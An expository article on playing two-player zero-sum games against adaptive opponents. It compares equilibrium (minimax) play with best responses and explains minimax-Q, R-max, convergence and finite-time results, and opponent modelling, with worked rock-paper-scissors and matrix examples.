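# Nash Equilibrium versus Best Response for Learning Agents Facing an Adaptive Adversary

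## Zero-sum games, best responses and opponents that adapt

In a zero-sum game, such as chess or two-player poker, one player's gain is exactly the other's loss. An agent that plays such a game repeatedly can use an equilibrium strategy, which guarantees at least a certain average result whoever the opponent is. Or it can estimate how the opponent plays and choose the strategy that earns the most against that estimate, called a best response. The best response earns more against a weak opponent, but it can lose heavily to an adaptive opponent, one whose play depends on what the agent has done before.

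The same choice arises outside board games. *A Survey of Learning in Multiagent Environments* (Hernandez-Leal, Kaisers and colleagues, 2017) mentions the protection of wildlife and fisheries, where attackers change their behaviour so that guards can't predict it. A patrol that always covers the spot where poachers struck most often last month is playing a best response to last month's poachers, and poachers who notice will go somewhere else. By convention, the "agent" is the player whose choice is under discussion, and the "opponent" is the other player.

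### Matrix games and the game value

The simplest zero-sum game lasts one round. Both players choose an action at the same moment, and a table gives the agent's payoff for every pair of actions. The opponent's payoff is the same number with its sign reversed. This is a matrix game, and rock-paper-scissors is the usual example, with a win worth 1 and a loss worth −1:

| Agent plays | Opponent plays rock | Opponent plays paper | Opponent plays scissors |
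|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | 0 | −1 | +1 |
| Paper | +1 | 0 | −1 |
| Scissors | −1 | +1 | 0 |

In rock-paper-scissors, an opponent who can guess the agent's action wins every time, so the agent has reason to be unpredictable. It can do this with a mixed strategy, which means choosing actions at random with fixed probabilities, such as rock half the time and paper the other half. A pure strategy is a single action.

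Which mixture should the agent choose? In 1994 Littman, in *Markov games as a framework for multi-agent reinforcement learning*, took over game theory's answer: judge each strategy by its result against the opponent that makes it look worst, and pick the strategy whose worst result is best. As a formula:

V = max over p of min over o of Σₐ p(a) · R(a, o)

R(a, o) is the payoff when the agent plays a and the opponent plays o, and p(a) is the probability that the agent plays a, so the sum is the average payoff of the mixture p against the action o. The minimum picks the opponent action that gives p its lowest average payoff. Single actions are enough here because the payoff against an opponent's mixture is an average of the payoffs against single actions, and an average is never below its lowest member. The maximum then picks the mixture for which this lowest payoff is highest. V is the game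 value, the highest average payoff an agent can guarantee against every opponent.

For rock-paper-scissors the sum is short enough to do by hand. If a mixture guarantees V, it must earn at least V against each of the three actions:

- against rock, p(paper) − p(scissors) ≥ V
- against paper, p(scissors) − p(rock) ≥ V
- against scissors, p(rock) − p(paper) ≥ V

Adding the three lines cancels everything on the left and leaves 0 ≥ 3V, so no mixture guarantees more than 0. To guarantee exactly 0, paper must be at least as likely as scissors, scissors at least as likely as rock, and rock at least as likely as paper. Only playing each with probability one third satisfies all three conditions. Linear programming, a standard technique for maximising a quantity under constraints like these, solves the same problem for bigger tables.

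The formula has the agent moving first, in a sense. Shoham and Leyton-Brown (2009), in the textbook *Multiagent Systems*, describe the agent committing to a mixture and the opponent replying after learning the mixture, but not the action that will be drawn from it. The roles can also be reversed, with the opponent committing and the agent replying. Replying is never worse than committing, so the amount the agent can guarantee itself is at most the amount the opponent can hold it to. Etessami (2016), in *AGTA*, a set of lecture notes on algorithmic game theory, remarks that this is obvious. It is less obvious why the two amounts should be equal, and they can differ when players must commit to single actions. In rock-paper-scissors, whoever commits to one action loses, so the agent can guarantee only −1 and the opponent can hold it only to +1. When players can mix, the two amounts are equal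 in every two-player zero-sum game with finitely many actions. John von Neumann proved this result, the minimax theorem, in 1928. The value of the game therefore does not depend on who commits.

### Nash equilibrium

In *Equilibrium Points in n-Person Games*, Nash (1950) defined an equilibrium point, now called a Nash equilibrium, as a list of strategies, one for each player, such that no player can gain by changing strategy while the others keep theirs. He proved that every game with finitely many players and actions has at least one, provided players may choose their actions at random.

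In two-player zero-sum games, the Nash equilibrium strategies are exactly the minimax strategies, even though the definition of equilibrium doesn't mention worst cases. Shoham and Leyton-Brown give a short proof. Take any equilibrium and let v be the agent's payoff in it. The opponent is playing a best response, which minimizes the agent's payoff because the game is zero-sum, so the agent's strategy guarantees at least v. If another strategy guaranteed more, the agent could switch to it and earn more than v against the same opponent, so the original pair would not have been an equilibrium. Therefore v is the value of the game. Conversely, any two minimax strategies, one for each player, form an equilibrium.

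It follows that each player gets the same expected payoff in every equilibrium of such a game, as Nash pointed out. The equilibria are also interchangeable, meaning that one player's strategy from one equilibrium and the other player's strategy from another also form an equilibrium (Cloud, Wang and Kerr, 2022, *Anticipatory Fictitious Play*). We can therefore speak of "an equilibrium strategy" for one player without specifying which equilibrium the opponent is playing.

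Other games can lack both properties. In the Battle of the Sexes, a wife and husband choose separately between two films. If both go to her favourite, she gets 2 and he gets 1. If both go to his, she gets 1 and he gets 2. If they go to different films, both get 0. Going together to either film is an equilibrium, but the two equilibria have different payoffs. If each spouse plays their strategy from a different equilibrium, they go to different films and get 0.

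In a third equilibrium, each spouse goes to his or her own favourite with probability 2/3 and earns 2/3 on average. The wife can also guarantee herself an average of 2/3 whatever her husband does, but only by going to her favourite with probability 1/3. If she plays the equilibrium mixture and he always goes to his own film, she earns only 1/3 on average. Her equilibrium strategy therefore doesn't guarantee her the equilibrium payoff if he deviates from his.

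The guarantee depends on there being only two players as much as on the game being zero-sum. Shoham and Leyton-Brown observe that any game becomes zero-sum if one adds a dummy player who does nothing and absorbs the difference, so the label means little with three or more players. *Student of Games* (2021), which presents a single learning algorithm for games like chess and games like poker, covers only two-player zero-sum games because the guarantee means less in other games and it is unclear how well equilibrium play would do there.

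### Best response and exploitability

A best response is a strategy that earns the most against one particular opponent strategy. The payoff of a mixed strategy is a weighted average of the payoffs of its actions, so some single action is always a best response. An agent that fully maximizes its payoff against a particular opponent strategy therefore tends to become completely predictable.

Suppose an opponent plays rock 50% of the time, paper 25% and scissors 25%. Paper then wins half the rounds, ties a quarter and loses a quarter, for an average of +0.25 a round. Rock averages 0 and scissors −0.25, so always-paper is the best response. Now suppose the opponent catches on and switches to scissors:

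| Agent's strategy | Against 50% rock, 25% paper, 25% scissors | Against all scissors | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| One third each (equilibrium) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Always rock | 0 | +1 | −1 |
| Always paper | +0.25 | −1 | −1 |
| Always scissors | −0.25 | 0 | −1 |

One round against scissors cancels the profit from four rounds against the rock-lover. Always-paper therefore earns more than the equilibrium strategy only if the opponent counter-attacks in fewer than one round in five, and the agent may have no way of knowing in advance whether that will be the case.

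The equilibrium strategy has its own drawback. It earns 0 against the rock-lover, as the first row shows, and against every other opponent. Rock-paper-scissors is an extreme case. An equilibrium strategy can win when the opponent makes mistakes, as *Student of Games* notes, because some mistakes lose points whatever the agent does. If the game had a fourth action that lost to the other three, the equilibrium agent would gain a point each time the opponent used it. But the agent does not look for mistakes, and it would have to depart from the equilibrium to exploit a preference for rock.

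Exploitability is how far a strategy's payoff falls below the game value against an opponent that plays the best response to it. It is 0 for the equilibrium strategy, 0.25 for the rock-lover, and 0 − (−1) = 1 for always-paper, the worst possible in this game. For a pair of strategies, Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020), in *Approximate Exploitability*, average the two exploitabilities. They point out that this average can be computed without knowing the game value, because one player's value is the negative of the other's and the two cancel. It is enough to find the best response to each strategy and average what the two responses earn. For always-paper against the rock-lover, that gives (1 + 0.25) / 2 = 0.625.

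Exploitability is a blunt measure because it reflects only the worst case. Timbers and colleagues compare a strong chess program that loses to one particularly clever line of play with a program that always resigns. The first is plainly the better player, but both are maximally exploitable.

### Many rounds and many states

In a repeated game, the same players play the same matrix game round after round and remember what happened, so their strategies can depend on the past. For example, tit-for-tat cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's last move. It won Robert Axelrod's tournament for the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by betraying the other, though both would be better off if neither did. An agent that plays its equilibrium strategy independently in every round ignores the past. Its guarantee still holds in the repeated game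 because earlier rounds don't help the opponent predict the outcome of the agent's next random draw.

A Markov game, also called a stochastic game, has several states, and the two players' actions together set the reward and the probabilities of the next state. In soccer on a small grid, for example, a state is the players' positions and which of them has the ball. Lloyd Shapley introduced these games in the 1950s and proved that in the two-player zero-sum case there is an equilibrium in which each player's mixture depends only on the current state. Fink later extended the existence result to games that are not zero-sum, as *On the complexity of computing Markov perfect equilibrium in general-sum stochastic games* recounts. A discount factor γ below 1 usually makes later rewards count for less than early ones, and γ can also be seen as the probability that the game continues after the current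 move. A Markov game with one state is a repeated matrix game. If the opponent has only one action, a Markov game is a Markov decision process, the standard model of a single agent in an environment with fixed rules.

Q-learning, which Christopher Watkins devised in 1989, is a way to learn good play in a Markov decision process by trial and error, without knowing the rules beforehand. The agent keeps a table of Q-values. The entry Q(s, a) estimates the total future reward that follows from taking action a in state s and playing as well as possible from then on. Suppose the agent takes a in s, receives reward r and lands in state s′. It then corrects the entry:

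Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α · [ r + γ · max over b of Q(s′, b) − Q(s, a) ]

The bracketed term is the difference between what the step turned out to be worth and the value predicted from the table. The learning rate α, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much of that difference is used to correct the entry. Watkins and Peter Dayan proved that the table converges to the true values if the agent tries every action in every state infinitely often and α shrinks slowly enough. Once the table has converged, the agent can play well by taking the action with the highest entry in each state.

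The proof also requires the environment to stay the same. A fixed opponent meets this condition even if it plays randomly. Timbers and colleagues note that fixing one player's strategy turns the game into a single-agent environment whose optimal policy is the best response. An opponent that is also learning violates the condition because its strategy changes as it learns, and Littman objected to the standard theory because it leaves out other adaptive agents.

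Rock-paper-scissors shows how a learning agent can lose to an opponent that adapts. There is one state, and with γ = 0 each table entry is a running estimate of an action's payoff. Against the opponent that favors rock, the entries settle near 0 for rock, +0.25 for paper and −0.25 for scissors, so the agent plays paper. If the opponent also learns and switches to scissors, paper is worth −1 and rock +1, but the table still has the old numbers. With a learning rate of 0.1, the agent loses three rounds before paper's entry drops below rock's, going from 0.25 to 0.125, then 0.0125, then −0.089. Those three losses cancel the expected profit from twelve earlier rounds.

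A smaller learning rate makes this worse, and the convergence proof requires the rate to shrink. At a rate of 0.01, the agent must lose 23 rounds before it switches actions. Once it switches to rock, the opponent has an incentive to learn paper, and the cycle repeats. Hernandez-Leal and colleagues call this by its established name, the moving target problem.

One broad fix is to learn values that hold against any opponent, as minimax-Q does by solving a small matrix game in each state. The other is opponent modelling, in which the agent estimates the opponent's strategy from its past play and responds to the estimate. How well either works depends heavily on the opponent.

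### Kinds of opponent

Hernandez-Leal and colleagues describe an opponent by the rule that turns the history of play into its next strategy. This gives a natural way to rank opponents, according to how much goes into the rule. From easiest to hardest:

1. A fixed opponent uses the same mixed strategy in every round, like the rock-lover. The agent can simply count. Even so, luck hides the pattern for a while: it takes about 44 rounds before the expected average profit from paper stands two standard errors above zero.

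2. Some opponents change but are indifferent to the agent. Picture one that favours rock for a hundred rounds and scissors for the next hundred, on a schedule that it wrote down before the game. The agent must notice the change and forget old evidence. It need not worry that its own play caused the change, and so it can work out exactly what any other sequence of actions would have earned.

3. An opponent may react to the last few rounds, as tit-for-tat does. Take one that always plays whatever beats the agent's previous action. Every agent that repeats a single action loses to it each round. An agent that sees the rule can cycle through rock, scissors and paper in that order and win each round after the first. The trick is to treat the recent rounds as the state of a Markov decision process. The environment is then fixed again and ordinary Q-learning applies.

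4. A learning opponent revises its strategy in the light of everything so far, perhaps with Q-learning of its own. A short window of recent rounds no longer captures its condition, and the agent cannot look inside its table. Every action the agent takes is also a piece of evidence for the opponent, so a profitable habit tends to destroy the conditions that made it profitable.

5. The hardest opponent knows the agent's algorithm. It can run the same algorithm on the same history and compute the probabilities with which the agent will act next. Only the roll of the dice stays hidden. A learner that always takes its highest-valued action has no dice, and loses every round of rock-paper-scissors.

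The last three kinds of opponent are adaptive. The one that knows the algorithm is the opponent in Shoham and Leyton-Brown's story, who hears the agent's mixture before replying. The minimax formula gives the most an agent can guarantee against this opponent. That guarantee still holds against easier opponents, but it may be far less than the agent could have earned.

### Two meanings of "diverge"

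People who compare these approaches often write that they diverge, and the word can stand for two unrelated things.

Nash equilibrium and best response can give different strategies in the same situation. Against an opponent who favors rock, the equilibrium strategy is to play rock, paper and scissors one third of the time each, and the best response is to always play paper. An agent could follow either strategy for a million rounds without switching. The choice between them depends on how the agent expects the opponent to behave in later rounds.

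A learning process can also fail to settle. If two players in rock-paper-scissors each play whatever beats the other's last action, they will cycle through the three actions forever. Cloud and colleagues plot fictitious play, in which each player best-responds in every round to the frequencies of all the other's past actions. In rock-paper-scissors those frequencies spiral slowly towards the equilibrium, while the players' current actions keep changing. Milionis, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2023), in *An impossibility theorem in game dynamics*, proved that no learning dynamics meeting a minimal set of requirements can lead to Nash equilibrium in every game. Their theorem is about games in general, not just two-player zero-sum games, where the frequencies in fictitious play do converge to equilibrium.

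A best-responding agent can settle on a strategy that differs from the equilibrium strategy. In rock-paper-scissors, it learns to play paper against an opponent that favors rock, and keeps playing it. Against a copy of itself, it may never settle on a strategy.

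## Playing the equilibrium: the case for minimax and how minimax-Q learns it

A Markov decision process always has a policy, a rule for choosing actions in each state, that does at least as well as every other policy from every starting state. Many games have no such policy because the best choice depends on the opponent, as in rock-paper-scissors. For this reason, Littman judges each policy by its worst result. He admits that this criterion is cautious, since it ranks a policy that can force a draw with anybody above one that wins heavily against some opponents and loses heavily to others.

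The agent needs no information about the opponent to follow this rule, and the guarantee holds however the opponent changes its play. Littman notes that the criterion is also useful without an opponent. Matthias Heger applied it to a single agent in an uncertain environment by treating chance as the adversary, and the resulting agent avoids risks.

Littman came to the problem through sumo, a video game his mentor David Ackley had designed. In *A Retrospective for "Markov games that people play"*, Littman recalls realising that Q-learning would never produce a good strategy for sumo, because a player needs some random behaviour to fake out the opponent.

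### The minimax-Q algorithm

Littman's minimax-Q algorithm stores a value for each pair of agent and opponent actions in a state, whereas ordinary Q-learning stores one for each of the agent's actions. Q(s, a, o) estimates the total future reward when the agent plays a and the opponent plays o in state s, and both play their minimax strategies from then on.

For any one state, these entries form a table with a row for each of the agent's actions and a column for each of the opponent's. That is a matrix game, and the agent solves it as if the entries were final payoffs. The solution gives a mixture π(s, ·) to play in that state and a value V(s), which is what the state is worth to the agent. The algorithm runs as follows:

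1. Set every Q and every V to 1, give all actions equal probability in every state, and set the learning rate α to 1.
2. In state s, choose an action at random with a small probability (0.2 in Littman's experiments). Otherwise draw an action from π(s, ·).
3. Observe the opponent's action o, the reward r and the next state s′, then correct one entry:

   Q(s, a, o) ← (1 − α) · Q(s, a, o) + α · [ r + γ · V(s′) ]

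4. Solve the matrix game for s again, and store the new mixture and the new value.
5. Multiply α by a constant just below 1. Littman used 0.9999954, which takes α from 1 to 0.01 over a million steps.

Step 4 is a linear program. The unknowns are the probabilities p(a) and a number v:

maximise v, subject to Σₐ p(a) · Q(s, a, o) ≥ v for every o, with the p(a) non-negative and adding up to 1

Each column gives one constraint, just as each of the opponent's actions gave one line in the rock-paper-scissors calculation. V(s) is the largest v that satisfies all the constraints.

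Solving a linear program on every step is slow, which concerned Littman. He suggested that approximate solutions might be good enough, or methods that start from the previous solution, since the program changes only a little between visits to a state. Games where the players take turns, such as checkers or backgammon, don't need a linear program. The player who moves second has seen the other's move, so neither needs to randomise, and V(s) is the largest row minimum in the table.

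### One update by hand

Suppose the agent has just arrived in a state s′ where the current estimates are:

| | Opponent plays left | Opponent plays right |
|---|---|---|
| Agent plays up | 2 | −1 |
| Agent plays down | −1 | 1 |

If the agent plays up with probability p, it averages 2p − (1 − p) = 3p − 1 against left and −p + (1 − p) = 1 − 2p against right. Raising p helps against left and hurts against right, so the worse of the two averages is highest where they are equal, at p = 0.4. The agent therefore plays up 40% of the time and down 60%, and averages 0.2 against either column, so V(s′) = 0.2.

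In the previous state s, the agent played up, the opponent played left, and the reward was 0. Suppose the old entry for that pair of actions is 0.5, with γ = 0.9 and α = 0.1. The new estimate is 0 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18, so the updated entry is 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.18 = 0.468.

If the opponent had so far played left and right equally often in s′, up would have averaged 0.5 and down 0, so ordinary Q-learning would have valued s′ at 0.5 and used 0.45 in place of 0.18. The higher figure is correct as long as the opponent keeps playing half and half. Minimax-Q uses the figure the agent can count on if the opponent changes its play.

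The last step is to solve s again. Suppose its table had 0.5 in the up-left and down-right corners and 0 in the other two, so the agent played up and down equally often and V(s) was 0.25. With 0.468 in the up-left corner, the mixture becomes 51.7% up and 48.3% down, and V(s) falls to about 0.242. The agent plays up slightly more often, even though up has become slightly worse, because the worst-case rule accounts for the opponent's best reply. Against the old mixture, the opponent would now do better by playing left, and playing up more often removes that advantage.

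### Why the values converge

If the agent knows the rules of the game, it can repeatedly sweep through all the states, solving the matrix game at each one with its current estimates of the next states' values. Shapley proved in 1953 that these sweeps converge, and Kalogiannis (2021), in *Shapley's Stochastic Games*, restates the proof in modern notation.

If no entry of a matrix game changes by more than d, the value of the game changes by at most d. If the agent keeps its old optimal mixture after the change, its average payoff against each column falls by at most d, so it can still guarantee the old value minus d. Applying the same argument with the old and new games swapped shows that the value can't rise by more than d.

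The other fact is that the discount factor γ shrinks errors in the value estimates. Suppose the estimated state values are wrong by at most e. Each entry in a state's table is a reward plus γ times an average of next-state values, so each entry is wrong by at most γe. By the previous argument, the state's value is then also wrong by at most γe. Every sweep therefore multiplies the largest error by γ or less, whatever the starting guess. With γ = 0.9, 22 sweeps cut the error to about a tenth. Only one set of values can stay unchanged under a sweep, because a sweep shrinks the gap between any two different sets.

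In Shapley's version, play ends after each move with probability at least s, and 1 − s takes the place of the discount factor γ.

He also had to show that solving each state separately gives a good strategy for the whole game. If the game stopped after t steps and the agent received the value of the state it had reached as a final reward, playing each state's minimax mixture would guarantee it at least the value of the starting state, no matter what the opponent remembers or plans. The real game differs only in what happens after step t, which matters less and less as t grows. So the agent can keep this guarantee in the real game using only the current state, even if the opponent uses the full history.

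A learning agent has a harder job because it doesn't know the rewards or transition probabilities and updates one Q-value at a time from a single noisy sample. In 1994 Littman thought minimax-Q should converge but could not prove it, and he had not heard of Shapley's result. Littman and Szepesvári proved convergence in *A Generalized Reinforcement-Learning Model* (1996).

Their proof treats sampling noise separately from errors in the next states' values. If those values were exactly right, each entry would be a running average of noisy samples with the correct mean, and a theorem that Herbert Robbins and Sutton Monro published in 1951 shows that such averages converge. The values are wrong at first, but their error is multiplied by γ before it enters an update, so each correction replaces part of an old error with something smaller. As long as the corrections never die out, the largest error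 in the table goes to zero.

The correct entries in minimax-Q's table stay the same even if the opponent changes its strategy every round. Once the agent has recorded the opponent's action o, the reward and the next state depend only on the rules of the game, and the agent computes V(s′) from its own table without considering how the opponent usually plays there. Minimax-Q therefore avoids the moving target problem, provided that the agent visits every entry.

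### The exact conditions

Littman and Szepesvári's theorem covers games with finitely many states and actions and a discount factor below 1. It also requires that:

- the next state comes from the game's fixed transition probabilities for the current state and pair of actions;
- the reward has finite variance, and its average is the true average reward for that state and pair of actions;
- the rule that turns a table into a state value never magnifies differences between tables, and does not itself depend on the rewards or transition probabilities (minimax passes, by the argument about d above);
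- for every entry Q(s, a, o), the learning rates used in its updates add up to infinity, while their squares add up to a finite number.

If all of this holds, the whole table converges to the true values with probability 1.

The learning rates must add up to infinity so that an entry can move any distance from a bad starting guess, and their squares must have a finite sum so that the noise eventually averages out. A rate of 1/n on an entry's nth update meets both conditions, because 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit while the squares add up to about 1.64. Littman's 1994 schedule fails the first condition because it multiplies the rate by 0.9999954 at each step, which gives a total of only about 217,000 over an endless run, shared among all the entries. This hardly matters for an experiment that stops after a million steps, but strictly speaking the theorem doesn't cover the schedule.

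The learning rates for each entry must sum to infinity. Since no rate is larger than 1, the agent must update every entry infinitely often, which requires the players to try every pair of actions infinitely often in every state. Random exploration ensures that the agent keeps trying all of its own actions. With five actions and an exploration probability of 0.2, it plays each action with a probability of at least 4% on each visit to a state. But the agent can't control what the opponent plays, and if the opponent never plays some action, that column of the table stays at its initial values.

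Exploration also lowers the payoff the agent can guarantee while it lasts. In the state s′ above, an agent that picks at random a fifth of the time plays up with probability 0.42 instead of 0.4, and against an opponent that always plays right it averages 0.16, where the minimax mixture would earn 0.2. The minimax guarantee holds for the strategy the agent ends up with, but not quite for the agent while it is still learning. For a single agent, George John proposed valuing each state on the assumption that exploration will never stop, and Littman and Szepesvári's theorem covers his rule too.

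### R-max: a guarantee in finite time

A theorem about the limit doesn't bound how long the agent must wait, and an opponent in a zero-sum game has an incentive to prolong the wait. *R-max* (Brafman and Tennenholtz, 2002) addresses both problems by having the agent learn the rules of the game instead of a table of Q-values. For each pair of actions in each state, the agent records the reward and how often each next state followed. Until it has seen a pair often enough to trust the record, it assumes that the pair gives Rmax, the largest reward in the game, and leads to an imaginary state where every pair gives Rmax forever. The agent then calculates the strategy with the best worst case over the next T steps of this partly imaginary game. It plays that strategy for T steps, or until it has learned a new pair, and then recalculates.

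R-max has no separate setting for exploration. E3, an earlier single-agent algorithm by Michael Kearns and Satinder Singh, decides explicitly when to explore and when to collect reward. Brafman and Tennenholtz doubted that this could work in a game, because the opponent may be able to stop an exploring agent from learning anything. An R-max agent's fictional model can overstate rewards but never understate them, so the agent expects to guarantee at least as much as it could in the real game. If the opponent keeps to pairs that the agent already knows, the model is accurate there and the agent earns the amount it expected. If the opponent steers play towards an unknown pair, the agent may earn little, but it learns something, and it has only a limited number of things to learn.

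Brafman and Tennenholtz make this exact. For any opponent and any c between 0 and 1, either the agent's average reward over the next T steps is within c of the optimum, or its chance of meeting an unknown pair in those steps is at least c/Rmax. From this they prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the agent's average reward comes within 2ε of the optimum after a number of steps polynomial in the number of states N, the number of actions k, T, 1/ε and 1/δ. Here T is the mixing time of the optimal strategy, the number of steps it needs before its average reward settles to within ε of its long-run level against any opponent. The agent must recognise states, see the opponent's actions and the payoffs, and know Rmax beforehand. It need not know T, since it can try 1, 2, 3 and so on in turn.

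Unlike the convergence theorem for minimax-Q, this result holds even if some pairs of actions never occur. An agent may never learn the minimax strategy and still earn at least what that strategy guarantees. In a repeated matrix game the method is very simple, because the agent needs to observe each pair only once. An agent that didn't know the rules of rock-paper-scissors could encounter an unknown payoff at most nine times, once for each pair of actions.

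A polynomial bound can still be very large. The proof requires roughly (4 · N · T · Rmax / ε)³ samples of each pair in each state. For ten states, a mixing time of ten, rewards up to 1 and ε = 0.1, that is 64 billion samples per pair. Brafman and Tennenholtz wrote that the bound was unlikely to be a useful practical guarantee in large environments, and that they had little intuition about how well the algorithm would do in practice. Their result also concerns average reward over a long run. With discounting, an agent can never make up for the reward it lost while learning.

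Looking back, Littman considers R-max a major improvement on his own paper. A method like minimax-Q is still useful because it needs no model of the game, but he finds the guarantees for R-max much nicer. They concern how many mistakes the agent makes over its lifetime against an opponent with no reason to cooperate.

### How fast minimax-Q learns

It took much longer for anyone to bound the speed of minimax-Q itself. Lee (2023), in *Finite-Time Analysis of Minimax Q-Learning for Two-Player Zero-Sum Markov Games*, did so with a tool from control theory, the switching system, whose rule of motion jumps between several linear rules as it runs. In minimax-Q the jumps happen when a different action becomes the best or worst in some state. Lee traps the error in the table between two simpler systems, one always above it and one always below, and bounds those. For a constant learning rate α, the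 average error after k updates is at most

A · √α + B · ρᵏ + C · ρᵏᐟ², where ρ = 1 − α · d · (1 − γ)

A, B and C depend on the game, and d is the share of samples that go to the rarest combination of state and actions. The last two terms shrink exponentially. The first remains because updates with a constant learning rate keep adding noise. A smaller α reduces the first term but makes the other two shrink more slowly.

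The constants are very large. Even in the smallest interesting case, with one state, two actions each, even sampling and γ = 0.9, Lee's formula makes A about 68,000, so α must be under one four-billionth before the floor drops below 1. At that rate, the shrinking terms need more than a hundred billion updates to halve. Any real run on a table of four numbers would be far faster, so the formula shows what the error depends on but is nearly useless for predicting how long a run will take.

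Lee's assumptions also make learning easier than it would be in a real game. He treats the samples as independent draws from a fixed distribution, requires every combination to have a positive chance, and analyzes the alternating-move game, though he says the analysis carries over to simultaneous moves with small changes. Most importantly, he assumes that the opponent explores without interfering during learning and becomes an adversary only afterwards. R-max has a finite-time guarantee against an opponent that is hostile from the first move, but Lee's bound for minimax-Q does not cover that case.

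Diddigi, Kamanchi and Bhatnagar (2019), in *A Generalized Minimax Q-learning Algorithm for Two-Player Zero-Sum Stochastic Games*, found a way to speed up learning in some games. When a state can lead back to itself, its value depends partly on itself, and the agent can account for that at once instead of through later updates. Suppose every pair of actions leaves the state unchanged at least half the time. With γ = 0.9, each sweep then multiplies the error by at most 0.82 instead of 0.9, and cutting the error to a tenth takes 12 sweeps instead of 22. The method converges to the same state values. The gain disappears if even one pair of actions in one state always leads to a different state, which limits the method considerably.

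*Deep SOR Minimax Q-learning for Two-player Zero-sum Game* (2025) combines this speed-up with neural networks, but its theoretical analysis covers only a simpler, linear form of approximation, and it describes the finite-time theory of minimax Q-learning as largely underexplored. *Zero-sum turn games using Q-learning* (2025) recounts near-optimal bounds on both samples and computing time for discounted games with alternating moves. *Finite-Time Analysis of Q-Value Iteration for General-Sum Stackelberg Games* (Jeong and Lee, 2026) extends the switching-system method beyond zero-sum games to games in which one player commits first and the other replies. Most of the firm results still concern agents that store every value in a table. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) notes that reinforcement learning has no global convergence guarantees outside that setting.

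### The price of ignoring the opponent

Once minimax-Q has converged, the agent has the value of every state and a strategy that guarantees it, regardless of which opponent it trained against. Littman treated any difference between agents trained against different opponents as a sign that learning had not finished.

This is also the main complaint against the method, and it is a reasonable one. Suppose the agent plays the up-down game from the worked example as a repeated matrix game, and the opponent always plays left. Playing up every time would earn 2 a round, while the minimax mixture earns 0.2 on average. After a million rounds, the agent still plays down 60% of the time and loses a point each time it does. It observes every action the opponent takes, but uses those observations only to decide which entry to correct.

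Littman replies that an opponent can control an agent that responds to its habits, by leading the agent to learn a poor strategy and then exploiting it. In the up-down game, the agent earns 0.2 against both left and right while it is still mixing, so the opponent loses nothing extra by playing left. Once the agent has moved to always-up, the opponent switches to right and collects a point a round. An opponent that knows the agent's algorithm can time the switch perfectly. One that can only watch might wait until it has seen up five times in a row, which the minimax mixture would produce by chance about 1% of the time. The opponent loses 9 points more over those five rounds than it would at the game value, and it wins them back if the agent then takes eight rounds to react. An ordinary Q-learner with a learning rate of 0.1, exploring a fifth of the time, takes roughly twenty rounds.

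The minimax agent can't fall for this, because its mixture doesn't change in response to the opponent's play. An agent that shifts its play to exploit the opponent's habits loses some of that protection. Littman concedes that an agent that keeps adapting may, to some extent, not need it. This depends largely on how quickly the agent can undo what it has learned and whether the opponent is setting a trap. If the opponent always plays left, the minimax agent gives up 1.8 points per round for protection it doesn't need.

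## Modelling the opponent and playing the best response

Opponents rarely play an equilibrium strategy, though few are as predictable as one who always plays left. People have habits, and most programs have flaws. The case for opponent modelling is that an agent should find and exploit these weaknesses. *Bayesian Opponent Exploitation in Imperfect-Information Games* (Ganzfried and Sun, 2016) gives the example of an opponent who has played rock in each of the first thousand rounds of rock-paper-scissors. An equilibrium agent ignores this evidence and still plays paper only a third of the time.

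In poker, a program built to respond to a particular opponent's habits can win far more from that opponent than a program that plays near equilibrium. *Computing Robust Counter-Strategies* (Johanson, Zinkevich and Bowling, 2007) compared the two approaches in two-player Texas hold'em against A60, a failed experimental program. The near-equilibrium program won 93 thousandths of a small bet per hand from A60, while the program built to respond to A60's habits won 2,170. A player who always folds loses 750 in the same unit.

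One event at the AAAI Computer Poker Competition ranked programs by total winnings. Johanson and Bowling (2009), in *Data Biased Robust Counter Strategies*, report that the winners in two successive years lost to some opponents but won enough from the weakest to finish first.

### Rational and convergent learners

In 2001 Michael Bowling and Manuela Veloso proposed two criteria for a learner that faces other players:

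- A learner is rational if, whenever the other players' strategies become fixed, its own strategy converges to a best response to them.
- A learner is convergent if its own strategy settles, provided that the other players use algorithms from a stated class.

Minimax-Q is convergent but not rational. In Bowling and Veloso's counterexample, the opponent nearly always plays rock but occasionally plays paper or scissors, so every column of the table is updated. Minimax-Q converges to the equilibrium strategy, which earns 0 a round even against this opponent.

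Rationality guarantees nothing while the opponent's strategy is changing, so a rational learner may lose for as long as its opponent keeps adapting. In self-play, if both learners are rational and their strategies settle, each strategy is a best response to the other. The two strategies then form a Nash equilibrium, which neither learner had to compute. However, the strategies may never settle.

### The price of a wrong guess in one state

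Uther and Veloso (2003), in *Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, give an example state that is useful for comparing learners. The agent has two moves and the opponent three replies, though both players choose at the same moment. Each entry is the agent's estimated total future reward:

| | Reply 1 | Reply 2 | Reply 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First move | 500 | 150 | 375 |
| Second move | 175 | 450 | 200 |

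Solving this table like the up-down game gives a minimax mixture that plays the first move 53% of the time and the second 47%. This mixture averages 292 against replies 2 and 3 and more against reply 1, so it guarantees the agent an average of at least 292.

Suppose the agent has seen this opponent choose reply 1 on 20% of visits, reply 2 on 30% and reply 3 on 50%. Against these frequencies, the first move is worth an average of 0.2 × 500 + 0.3 × 150 + 0.5 × 375 = 332.5. The second is worth 0.2 × 175 + 0.3 × 450 + 0.5 × 200 = 270, so the best response is to play the first move every time. The minimax mixture would average 303 against the same opponent, so using the model gains about 30 points a visit.

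If the opponent switches to reply 2, the first move earns 150, which is 142 less than the minimax agent is guaranteed. That loss cancels the gains from nearly five earlier visits.

### Four learners

Plain Q-learning treats the opponent as part of the environment. Against a fixed opponent this is perfectly sound, as He, Boyd-Graber and colleagues (2016), in *Opponent Modeling in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, explain. If the opponent plays o in state s with a fixed probability π(o | s), the agent can average it out of the rules of the game:

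R(s, a) = Σₒ π(o | s) · R(s, a, o)

T(s, a, s′) = Σₒ π(o | s) · T(s, a, o, s′)

T is the probability of moving to state s′. These averages define an ordinary Markov decision process, and Q-learning finds the best policy for it. In the example state, the agent's two Q-table entries settle near 332.5 and 270, although it never records the opponent's replies.

Suppose the opponent then switches to reply 2 for good. With a learning rate of 0.1, the first move's entry drops below 270 after four visits, and the agent changes moves. But its entry for the second move is also out of date. That move is now worth 450, which the agent can learn only by playing it.

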